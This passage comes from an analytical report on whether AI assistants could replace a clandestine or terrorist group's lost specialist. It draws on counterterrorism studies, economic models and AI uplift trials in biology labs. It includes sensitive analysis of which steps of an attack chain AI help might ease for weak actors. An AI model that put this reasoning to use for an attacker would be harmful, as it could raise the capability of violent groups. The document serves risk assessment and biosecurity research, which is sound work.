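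In the model, preventive arrests account for most of the fall in bombings. Killing suspected terrorists appeared to attract enough recruits to raise the rate of bombings, while the deaths of Palestinian civilians were not associated with such a rise. But Kaplan and colleagues inferred recruitment from later attacks rather than observing it directly, so anything else that raised the rate after a killing, such as a decision to retaliate using existing members, could look like recruitment.

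Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, studied the same conflict and found that killing Palestinian leaders reduced actual violence. Intended violence rose when Israel killed few leaders and fell when it killed more. The two studies disagree about the effects of killings, but neither suggests that removing someone simply subtracts that person's contribution.

The stock model is also limited because it counts all members alike, so a group of 20 with one specialist looks the same as a group of 20 with ten. If the other 19 members depend on a single specialist, arresting the specialist does far more damage than the model predicts.

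*Killing Range* (Gill, Horgan and colleagues, 2013), a study of PIRA, comes closer to measuring skill. It compared PIRA's regional brigades from 1970 to 1998 by their size, their members' age, their technical expertise and the security forces' actions against them. Brigades with more technical expertise used bombs more carefully and killed significantly fewer civilians, which was one of PIRA's aims.

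When the security forces killed PIRA members, the brigade's bombs killed fewer people in total, but a year without civilian deaths from those bombs also became less likely. One explanation is that the brigade had lost careful, experienced people and their replacements made more mistakes. The result does not establish this, because the measure counts members killed without distinguishing specialists. The survivors may instead have cared less about civilians after seeing their colleagues die.

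Greater skill may not make a group deadlier. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, a broader study, found no statistically significant link between a group's experience and the severity of its deadly attacks, although experience did affect how soon the next attack came. The average first deadly attack was slightly more severe than the average deadly attack by a highly experienced group. This need not conflict with the PIRA result, because some groups use skill to kill fewer people, and an average across many groups would not show that.

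Some of the data needed for a better test exists. Gill and Horgan, cited in *Beyond binary*, sorted PIRA members into at least five overlapping roles, including gunman, gunrunner and bombmaker. A researcher could in principle compare what a unit did before and after it lost its technical specialist, but no published study appears to have done so across many groups.

Individual cases are hard to interpret. In January 1996 Israel killed Yahya Ayyash, the best-known bombmaker of the Palestinian group Hamas, and within two months Hamas carried out several suicide bombings in Israeli cities. Other members evidently already knew how to make bombs. But the case is weak evidence about groups whose specialist had taught nobody, and Hamas may have attacked sooner than it otherwise would have, for revenge.

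### How organizations forget

A group can also lose skills while all its members remain. Economists call this organizational forgetting and have studied it mainly in factories. Their work builds on the learning curve, the finding that the labour needed to make each unit falls by a roughly constant percentage every time a producer's accumulated experience doubles. Linda Argote and colleagues (1990) studied records from American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War and concluded that this experience faded quickly.

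Lanier Benkard (2000) applied the same idea to Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. The stock of experience follows a simple rule:

*E*(this month) = *δ* × *E*(last month) + *q*(last month)

Here *E* is the stock of experience, *q* is the number of units produced, and *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, no experience is lost. Benkard estimated *δ* at about 0.96, a loss of 4 percent a month or 39 percent a year.

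If a plant builds four aircraft a month and loses 4 percent of its accumulated experience each month, its stock of experience settles at 100 units, where it gains and loses four units a month. A year without production cuts the stock to 100 × 0.96¹², or about 61. If each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20 percent, the next aircraft takes about 17 percent more labour than before the stoppage. A year after the plant returns to its old pace, the stock has climbed only to about 76.

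The stable level is *q* ÷ (1 − *δ*), so it is proportional to the amount of work. An organization that practises half as often ends up with half the stock, even if nobody leaves. Secrecy limits practice, so a clandestine group may always be short of skill and lose more with each arrest.

Researchers dispute whether factories forget this fast. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using better data from the National Archives and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that Morris Kleiner and two economists who had worked at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas similarly challenged the aircraft result. They found that costs rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Strikes and parts shortages explained much of what others had attributed to forgetting. Managers had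 kept the production line going during the strikes, so the companies never stopped practising altogether.

The rate also seems to depend on the kind of work. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss of knowledge in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, by Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab, studied American military surgeons whose combat deployments interrupted their usual practice. But here, in the first two months after a surgeon came back, 48 percent more patients had to return to hospital. The surgeons regained their earlier standard within six months of resuming practice.

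A plausible reason for the difference is that an architectural firm keeps much of its knowledge in drawings and files, while a surgeon's skill needs regular use. The surgeons had the advantage of returning to a hospital with patients and colleagues. A group that has lost its specialist must start again with someone else, in hiding.

### What an assistant could preserve

Nobody has compared forgetting in clandestine groups with and without a chat assistant, so the effect of AI can only be inferred. In Benkard's formula, an assistant would mainly raise *δ* for explicit knowledge, since members could ask it for facts they had forgotten or had never learnt because the specialist handled that part. If this cut the monthly loss from 4 percent to 1 percent, an illustrative figure, 89 of the 100 units would survive an idle year instead of 61.

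But the assistant draws on what other people have published, and much of a group's valuable knowledge is what it worked out for itself, such as which supplier is reliable or why the last attempt failed. An assistant can keep that knowledge only if someone writes it down, which creates the kind of record that the leaders Price describes avoid and those Shapiro describes come to regret. Having a small AI unit ask the questions, as former members say Boko Haram did, would limit that exposure.

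Hands-on skill depends on doing the work (*q*). An assistant's explanations might reduce the number of attempts a successor needs, but the surgeons took months of ordinary practice to recover a skill they already had, and a newcomer would presumably need longer.

Trust would take even longer to rebuild. If the group relied on the lost specialist to judge which newcomers were safe, other members would have to earn that standing by working together over time. That is hard to start when the group has just suffered an arrest and suspects an informer.

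## Economic models and workplace studies: who gains when advice becomes cheap

When a specialist is arrested or killed, the effect on the group shows how much it depended on them. Such cases reveal less about what happens when the specialist stays and everyone else gets cheap advice from an AI system. Economists have studied that situation in lawful firms, where they can measure output and pay. In their models, the specialist can become more or less valuable.

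### An expert's time

The economist Luis Garicano set out the standard model in 2000, in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*. Workers solve common problems themselves and pass the rest to an expert, who specializes in them. This arrangement, which Garicano called a knowledge hierarchy, saves workers from learning how to handle rare problems and the expert from spending time on easy ones.

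The size of the team depends on the expert's time. Suppose each worker takes on one problem a day and solves a share *F* of problems alone. A team of *n* workers then brings the expert *n*(1 − *F*) questions a day. If each question takes a fraction *h* of the expert's day, the expert is fully occupied when *n* × *h* × (1 − *F*) = 1, so

*n* = 1 ÷ (*h*(1 − *F*))

Suppose a repair firm's mechanics each handle one repair a day and solve 80 percent of problems alone (*F* = 0.8), while their master spends a tenth of a day on each question (*h* = 0.1). The master can serve 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 mechanics, who together ask ten questions a day. If an assistant solves half of the problems the mechanics used to pass on, they need the master for only 10 percent of repairs, and the master can serve 100 mechanics.

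Partial automation can make an expert more valuable, because twice as many people now rely on them. But the expert still answers only ten questions a day, so the extra value must come from something other than answering more questions.

Suppose the master can solve 95 of every 100 problems. Without the assistant, 50 mechanics complete 40 repairs a day without the master and 47.5 with the master, so the master adds 7.5. With the assistant, 100 mechanics complete 90 repairs a day without the master and 95 with the master, so the master adds 5. If the firm cannot grow beyond 50 mechanics, the master adds only 2.5. Measured by repairs, the assistant is a substitute for the master in both cases, because it reduces the number the master adds.

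Pay can reverse this. Suppose the firm pays each mechanic the equivalent of 0.8 repairs a day, the number a mechanic could complete alone before the assistant arrived. At that point, a team of 50 leaves the firm 50 × (0.95 − 0.8) = 7.5 repairs a day before the master's own pay. If the mechanics' pay stays the same after the assistant arrives, a team of 100 leaves 100 × (0.95 − 0.8) = 15, and a master who is hard to replace can claim much of that. If competition pushes the mechanics' pay up to 0.9, only 100 × (0.95 − 0.9) = 5 are left. The master therefore gains if the team can grow and the mechanics do not capture the assistant's benefit through higher pay.

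Research on lawful firms suggests the basic mechanism is real. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used the earnings and organization of American lawyers to estimate that sharing out problems this way raises their production by at least 30 percent. The estimate depends on their model being roughly right, because no experiment compared law firms with and without this arrangement.

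Expert help also gives the people who receive it less reason to learn. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) presents a theory in which less skilled workers in teams with expert help learn and earn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone. The same could happen with a chat assistant, and a group that had come to rely on one would be in trouble if it lost access.

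### AI that advises and AI that works alone

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to this model. Each person in the model can solve some share of problems, from none to all. Firms can also rent AI agents, which all solve the same share. Ide and Talamàs compared AI that can only give advice with AI that can also do the routine work, and found that the two benefit different people.

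Advice-only AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most. They get help with hard problems without paying a human expert, and the AI cannot compete with them for routine work. The most knowledgeable people may gain or lose compared with a world without AI, because the AI competes with them as an adviser. Firms use it only if it is good enough. People who know almost as much as the AI still prefer to ask a human, because the AI could seldom solve a problem they couldn't.

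AI that can work alone tends to favour experts, who can direct large numbers of AI workers and deal only with the exceptions. If the AI's knowledge is about that of an ordinary worker before AI, the best experts move to supervising it, and the remaining human workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable people. Beginners then lose, unless the AI's knowledge is close to that of the most knowledgeable ordinary workers. If its knowledge is that of an expert before AI, beginners gain from its advice and the best experts gain from its labour. People in the middle, whose knowledge the AI matches, always lose.

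The model also gives a formula for what a top expert earns by supervising AI workers, and the repair firm's numbers fit it. With *h* = 0.1, an expert who can solve 95 percent of problems earns the equivalent of 7.5 repairs from AI that solves 80 percent, and 5 from AI that solves 90 percent. An expert who can solve everything earns 10 in either case. Specialists only slightly ahead of the AI therefore earn less as it improves, while those far ahead are safe for longer. If the AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people lose.

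Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI can count as basic in a rich economy and advanced in a poorer one, because the label depends on how it compares with the people already there. Something similar could be true of clandestine groups. An assistant that only saves time for trained engineers might know more than anyone in a group of beginners.

A chat assistant can only give advice on physical work, so the model implies that beginners gain most there. AI systems can increasingly do computer work on their own, which should help people who know what to ask for and can check the result. Their work still needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Crime forums provide more direct evidence on how skill matters in illegal computer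 work.

### Assumptions that fail in a secret group

Ide and Talamàs assume that everyone can see how much each person knows, that firms hire freely, and that every firm can use the same AI. These assumptions are roughly true of repair firms but mostly false of clandestine groups.

The biggest difference is trust, because the expert in the model only answers questions and never has to vouch for anyone. A secret group that has to worry about informers cannot double from 50 people to 100 just because its specialist has spare time. It is closer to the repair firm that cannot grow, where the master's contribution fell from 7.5 repairs to 2.5. Secrecy therefore makes an assistant more likely to replace the expert in answering questions, but not in vouching for people.

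In the formula, *h* measures only the expert's time, not the risk of discovery that each meeting brings in a secret group. That risk makes a human expert's team smaller than the formula implies, which again favours the assistant as a substitute.

The need for physical practice has the opposite effect. Ide and Talamàs limit their model to mental work and treat machines that can do skilled manual work as a separate technology. In the model, a worker who hears the right answer always succeeds, but Polanyi's apprentices and Collins's laser builders could hear a correct answer and still fail. If half of the mechanics' remaining problems depend on touch, the master still has to handle those, even if an assistant answers every factual question perfectly.

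Clandestine groups also have more limited access to assistants than firms do, because assistants may refuse to help them and developers can close their accounts. An assistant probably solves a smaller share of problems for a clandestine group than for a repair firm, and that share can fall suddenly.

In the model, the only loss from a wrong answer is the missing output. In a secret group, a wrong answer can injure someone or lead the police to other members. This makes people who can tell good advice from bad more valuable, and beginners are the least able to do that.

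The models therefore give no single prediction for clandestine groups, but they show which facts the answer depends on. Studies of ordinary work have measured some of those facts.

### Customer support agents and Kenyan business owners

The best-known workplace study is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). A company introduced an AI assistant for its customer support agents in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who already had it with those who did not yet. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use or ignore them. It was an advice-only system in Ide and Talamàs's sense.

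Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that access to the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 percent on average across 5,172 agents. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the 2023 version, the gain for novices and low-skilled workers was 34 percent, and the effect on the most skilled was minimal.

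Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. It had learnt partly from the company's own support conversations, so beginners were in effect getting suggestions based on what skilled colleagues did. The evidence for this is suggestive, as the researchers acknowledge, but it fits the result that the best agents had little to learn.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report two further findings that bear on Garicano's model. Customers became less likely to ask for a manager, so fewer problems moved up the hierarchy, as in the repair firm. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, where agents had little experience but the system still had enough examples to help.

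This is good evidence that an assistant can pass on part of an expert's skill in words. It applies poorly to clandestine groups, though, because the assistant was trained on the work of the company's best people, and a general-purpose chat assistant has not been trained on the work of a secret group's experts. Many of the problems that such a group cannot solve are also rarer than the ones where the support agents gained most.

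A trial with Kenyan business owners gave nearly the opposite result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some of 640 owners access to a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave the others a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved by just over 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

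Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, according to Otis and colleagues, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. The split in results comes from a subgroup comparison, so it is less certain than a result for the whole sample. Still, a loss for the weaker half is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap advice always helps beginners.

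The Kenyan result is also hard to reconcile with Ide and Talamàs. The adviser could only give advice, so in their model the least knowledgeable owners should have gained most. The model leaves out the step of judging whether the advice is good. A support agent receives one suggestion about one customer and soon sees whether it solved the problem, but a shop owner might receive ten sensible suggestions, have money for one, and wait months to learn whether it was a mistake.

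Much of a clandestine expert's work is more like the shop owner's than the support agent's, because plans are open-ended, feedback is slow, and a failure may have several possible causes. For such work, an assistant may widen the gap between groups with good judgement and groups without it. The support study is probably the better guide for translation and other tasks where a user can quickly see whether the result works.

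### Software developers

Both studies used early tools, and neither focused on experts. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has run trials with experienced software developers, and the trials' results have changed quickly.

The developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026) reports that in the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent longer). People who already knew their projects well apparently lost more time on the tools than they saved.

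In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero, and both estimates are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people who disliked working without AI.

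The latest follow-up avoids this problem by giving everybody AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all had the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so this figure measures only the advantage of one model over the other and cannot be added to the earlier results to give a total.

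Still, the sequence suggests that a finding about experts can go out of date within a year or two. The support study's first draft dates from April 2023, and its conclusion that the best workers gain little may not hold for current systems. METR's trials included no beginners, so they cannot test whether beginners gain more than experts.

These studies do show that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the first trial, developers overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR (2026). METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported that AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was asked. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, gave the lowest estimates of value. A former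 member of an armed group who says that AI was very useful may be overestimating its help too.

Faster work can also increase the demand for experts. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased developers' code output, but the companies' output of finished software rose by less. With AI agents, this was because people had to review the code. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

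The repair firm's assistant reduced the share of jobs that reached the master. A different assistant might let each mechanic attempt two repairs a day instead of one but solve no extra problems. Each mechanic would then bring the master twice as many questions, so by Garicano's formula the master could serve only 25 mechanics instead of 50 and would become the bottleneck. A clandestine group whose members used AI to produce more plans or designs, without getting better at judging them, would likewise depend more on whoever could judge them.

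### Chains of steps

Most of these studies measure separate tasks, so a worker who fails at one can go on to the next. Some projects, however, succeed only if every step does. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled such projects in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) to compare the risk of a deliberate biological attack by the large number of people with few resources with the risk from the much smaller number who are well resourced.

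In the model, an actor must complete several steps between intention and event. The chance of success at each step depends on the actor's power, a single measure that rises with resources. This chance follows an S-shaped curve, so extra power makes much more difference to actors in the middle than to the very weak or the very strong. Weak actors are common and powerful ones are rare.

If an attack occurs, the perpetrator is probably a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, because weak actors' small disadvantages at each step multiply. When the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

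An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect, though it doesn't estimate anything about real groups. Suppose a task has five steps. A weak actor has a 50 percent chance of completing each one, and a strong actor has a 90 percent chance. An assistant then makes some of the steps certain for both.

| Steps made certain | Weak actor succeeds | Strong actor succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 59% |
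| 1 | 6.3% | 66% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 3 | 25% | 81% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |

When one step becomes certain, the weak actor's chance of success doubles and the strong actor's rises by a ninth. But the strong actor gains more percentage points, 6.6 compared with 3.1 for the weak actor. "AI doubles the chances of novices" and "AI helps experts twice as much as novices" could therefore both describe this row of the table.

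The ratio shows how fast the danger from one kind of actor is growing. The percentage-point increase, multiplied by the number of actors who try, gives the expected number of additional successes. If there are ten weak actors for every strong one, the expected successes before any help are 0.31 for the weak actors and 0.59 for the strong one. If help makes one step certain, they are almost equal, at 0.63 and 0.66. If it makes two steps certain, the weak actors have more, at 1.25 to 0.73.

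The strong actor's larger gain in percentage points also disappears as help increases. When help makes three steps certain, each actor has gained about 22 points. When it makes four certain, the weak actor has gained 47 and the strong one 31. On this measure, modest assistance favours strong actors and extensive assistance favours weak ones, so a result for today's assistants may not hold for later ones.

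Steps are rarely equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the most difficult one mainly determines who succeeds. If an actor has a 90 percent chance at each of four steps and a 5 percent chance at the fifth, the overall chance is 3.3 percent. Making one of the easy steps certain raises it only to 3.6 percent, while making the hard one certain raises it to 66 percent. If the hardest step takes practice or a trusted contact, an assistant that improves everything else will make little difference to weak actors.

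The model is theoretical, and its main result depends on how much rarer powerful actors are and how steeply the chance of success rises with power. The invented example is simpler still because it allows each actor only one attempt. Actors who can survive failures and try again, as PIRA's engineers did, have a better chance than the table shows. This probably favours established groups with somewhere safe to work.

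An expert's value in a chain of steps also differs from an expert's value in the repair firm. Suppose an expert raises the weak actor's chance at one step from 50 to 90 percent. Without an assistant, this raises the overall chance from 3.1 to 5.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 points. If an assistant has already made another step certain, the same expert raises the overall chance from 6.3 to 11.3 percent, a gain of 5 points. The assistant doubles the expert's value by removing another possible point of failure. But if the assistant makes the expert's own step certain, the expert adds nothing. The effect on the expert's value therefore depends on whether the two help with the same steps. Studies of office work cannot show whether they do in physical tasks, though laboratory trials that compare beginners with trained people come closer.

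## Controlled experiments: beginners and trained people with and without an assistant

A clandestine group that loses a specialist may need an untrained person to learn a physical skill, which office work seldom requires. Researchers have recreated this problem lawfully in biology laboratories. They recruited people who had hardly ever done an experiment, gave some of them a chat assistant, and checked whether the experiments worked.

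These trials are the closest experimental test of whether an assistant can stand in for a mentor. Lab biology, like laser building, requires both explicit and tacit knowledge. Biologists publish instructions for most procedures, but students usually learn them by working beside someone skilled. Success is easy to check, since cells in a dish either survive or die. The researchers also decide at random who gets the assistant, which gives them a comparison that the case histories lack, because nobody could observe the same group without its teacher.

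None of the trials includes a mentor, though. The beginner trials compare the assistant only with search tools, so they can show that an assistant helps, but not how far it makes up for the lack of a mentor.

### The Active Site trial

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest trial, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so the group had some scientific background despite its limited lab experience.

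The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the researchers assigned the groups.

Participants worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff taught them safety but not technique, and set goals without explaining how to reach them. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post questions, and researchers blocked email and messaging. They could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

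The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. They represent the main stages of building a virus in a laboratory. Participants also did a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final measurement task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
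|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The researchers had committed to this comparison in advance, and it shows no benefit from AI, but it is very imprecise. If two more people with AI had finished, the completion rate would have been 7.8 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without it. The data are compatible with anything from a quarter as many successes with AI as without it to 2.6 times as many.

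Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

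The AI group did get further into the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at every step except the last one of the DNA task. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

Someone working alone who gets further but doesn't finish has still failed. In a group, that progress might be more useful, because a beginner who reaches the last few steps may need only a short visit from an expert. An assistant that got beginners through the early steps would let one expert help more of them, as in Garicano's model. The assistant would then partly replace experts, though nobody in this trial had an expert to call on.

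The few participants who completed all three core tasks were probably unusually able. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could start on the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both the DNA and virus tasks had completed all three. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, the rates in the table imply that 2.9 percent of the AI group and 2.2 percent of the internet group would have succeeded at both. The actual rates were about two and three times as high, respectively. With nine successes in total, this is only a hint, but it suggests that the same people tended to succeed at everything, whether or not they had AI.

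### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Collins called this kind of knowledge ostensive, and text conveys it poorly. The AI group averaged 23 messages a day, but their belief that the assistant was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth. Over the same period, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

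That cannot be the whole explanation. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group learnt to do it. The assistant gave no advantage in the DNA task, which depends more on planning and choosing the right materials. Models frequently recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

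In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models advise more accurately. This affects how long the trial's result will hold, because a better model does little for poor manual skills, but developers can fix bad advice and seem to have partly done so. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so it is unknown whether better advice would help more novices finish.

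The way participants used the models may also explain some of their difficulty. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have commented on pictures of their work. But participants who uploaded more images or used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, another SecureBio piece, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse, because misuse need not require advanced skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment. The Active Site trial partly supports their argument, since novices learnt a supposedly tacit skill from the internet alone. But 94 percent of the participants did not complete three harmless tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, which counts against it.

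Experts overestimated how well beginners would do. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people taken before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and forecasters with a strong general record came closest, at 8 and 16 percent. People who have long had a skill seem to forget how much they had to learn, which is one reason experts' written accounts leave things out.

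After learning the results, the forecasters expected about 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, given the evidence that bad advice caused part of the failure. Parry and colleagues also asked how a much larger effect would change the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters' median estimate of that risk would roughly double, so they evidently see laboratory skill as only one of the obstacles.

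### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial gave a more favourable impression of AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* covers ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to complete a three-day exercise with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

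On the first attempt, three of the five with AI and one of the five without it completed the exercise. With four successes among ten people, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the internet group, but one success on the first attempt and one more on the second make two.

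The comparison is also harder to interpret than Active Site's because experts stepped in when participants got stuck. The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their exercise was too easy, since people without AI could mostly complete it, and warned that the experts' help may have contributed to this. They argue that trials like this should record in detail how the assistance works and where it fails, instead of aiming for statistical significance. Their trial had only five people in each group, too few to expect a significant result, but its observations are useful.

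While preparing the experiment, the researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and talk, expecting untrained people to prefer it. Volunteers found it distracting and fell back on the text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none, a mistake that a mentor in the room would not make. The researchers then switched to o1, which participants questioned in writing. This seemed to solve these problems, although some participants said that o1's long answers slowed them down.

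### Answering questions and doing the work

AI helps beginners much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had also attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI outperformed them on three.

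The models were of the same generation as Active Site's, and some were identical, so the difference between a fourfold gain and no clear gain comes mostly from the tasks and the people, not from better AI.

The two studies show losses at different stages. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some of the loss occurs before any lab work begins. A novice may leave a relevant detail out of the question or overrule a correct answer. The Active Site trial also included the difficulty of carrying out an answer, since a person must find the right bottle, notice when something looks wrong, and repeat the work without contaminating it.

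Test questions also give the model help that it would not get in a laboratory. An expert writes each question in the right technical terms and includes the relevant facts. A beginner at the bench has to turn an observation like "it looks cloudy" into a useful question. The exchange resembles a master helping an apprentice diagnose a problem, except that the apprentice must make all the observations. An exam score therefore measures what the assistant could tell someone who asks well-formed questions.

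The fourfold figure has its own weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did the written problems, each working sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did the longer coding tasks, mostly one each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which probably makes the novices look better by comparison. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole fourfold gain, but the evidence that novices with AI outperform experts is weaker than the evidence that AI helps novices.

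The contrast suggests that an assistant can take over the desk work of a clandestine group's specialist before the bench work. A virtual planner's job consisted entirely of conversation, and so does much of the research and planning that members ask their specialists to do. The trials so far give little sign that a chat assistant replaces specialists in showing people how to do hands-on work.

### Trials with trained people

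In January 2024, OpenAI published an early study in which fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered written questions, some with GPT-4 and some with the internet alone. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the study is mainly of historical interest. However, its pattern is still a hypothesis today, that people who already know the field may get more out of the same assistant.

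Anthropic has since run several trials with biologists and described them in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult, already published laboratory procedure. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Graders scored the plans out of 96 points and counted critical failures, each of which would make the whole procedure fail.

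The biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The Mythos Preview group's plans averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Nobody produced a complete plan. The best plan had two critical failures, and all but two participants' plans had at least four.

The scores therefore rose a great deal while the number of workable plans stayed at zero. Cutting a plan's fatal errors from seven to four doesn't help a person who cannot find the remaining ones. Someone who can find and repair them has less left to do, so on this evidence the improvement helps most when a group already has such a person. The assistant would then complement expertise until the errors are nearly gone. Beginners would gain suddenly at that point, as weak actors do in a chain of steps when help makes most of the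 steps certain.

However, when Anthropic let the model do the task by itself with extra tools, it averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who were using it. The biologists' doctorates seem to have added little. But the model did only five runs alone, and small differences between groups mean little here. Biologists in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 failures with Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6, though they had four days instead of three in which to use their 16 hours.

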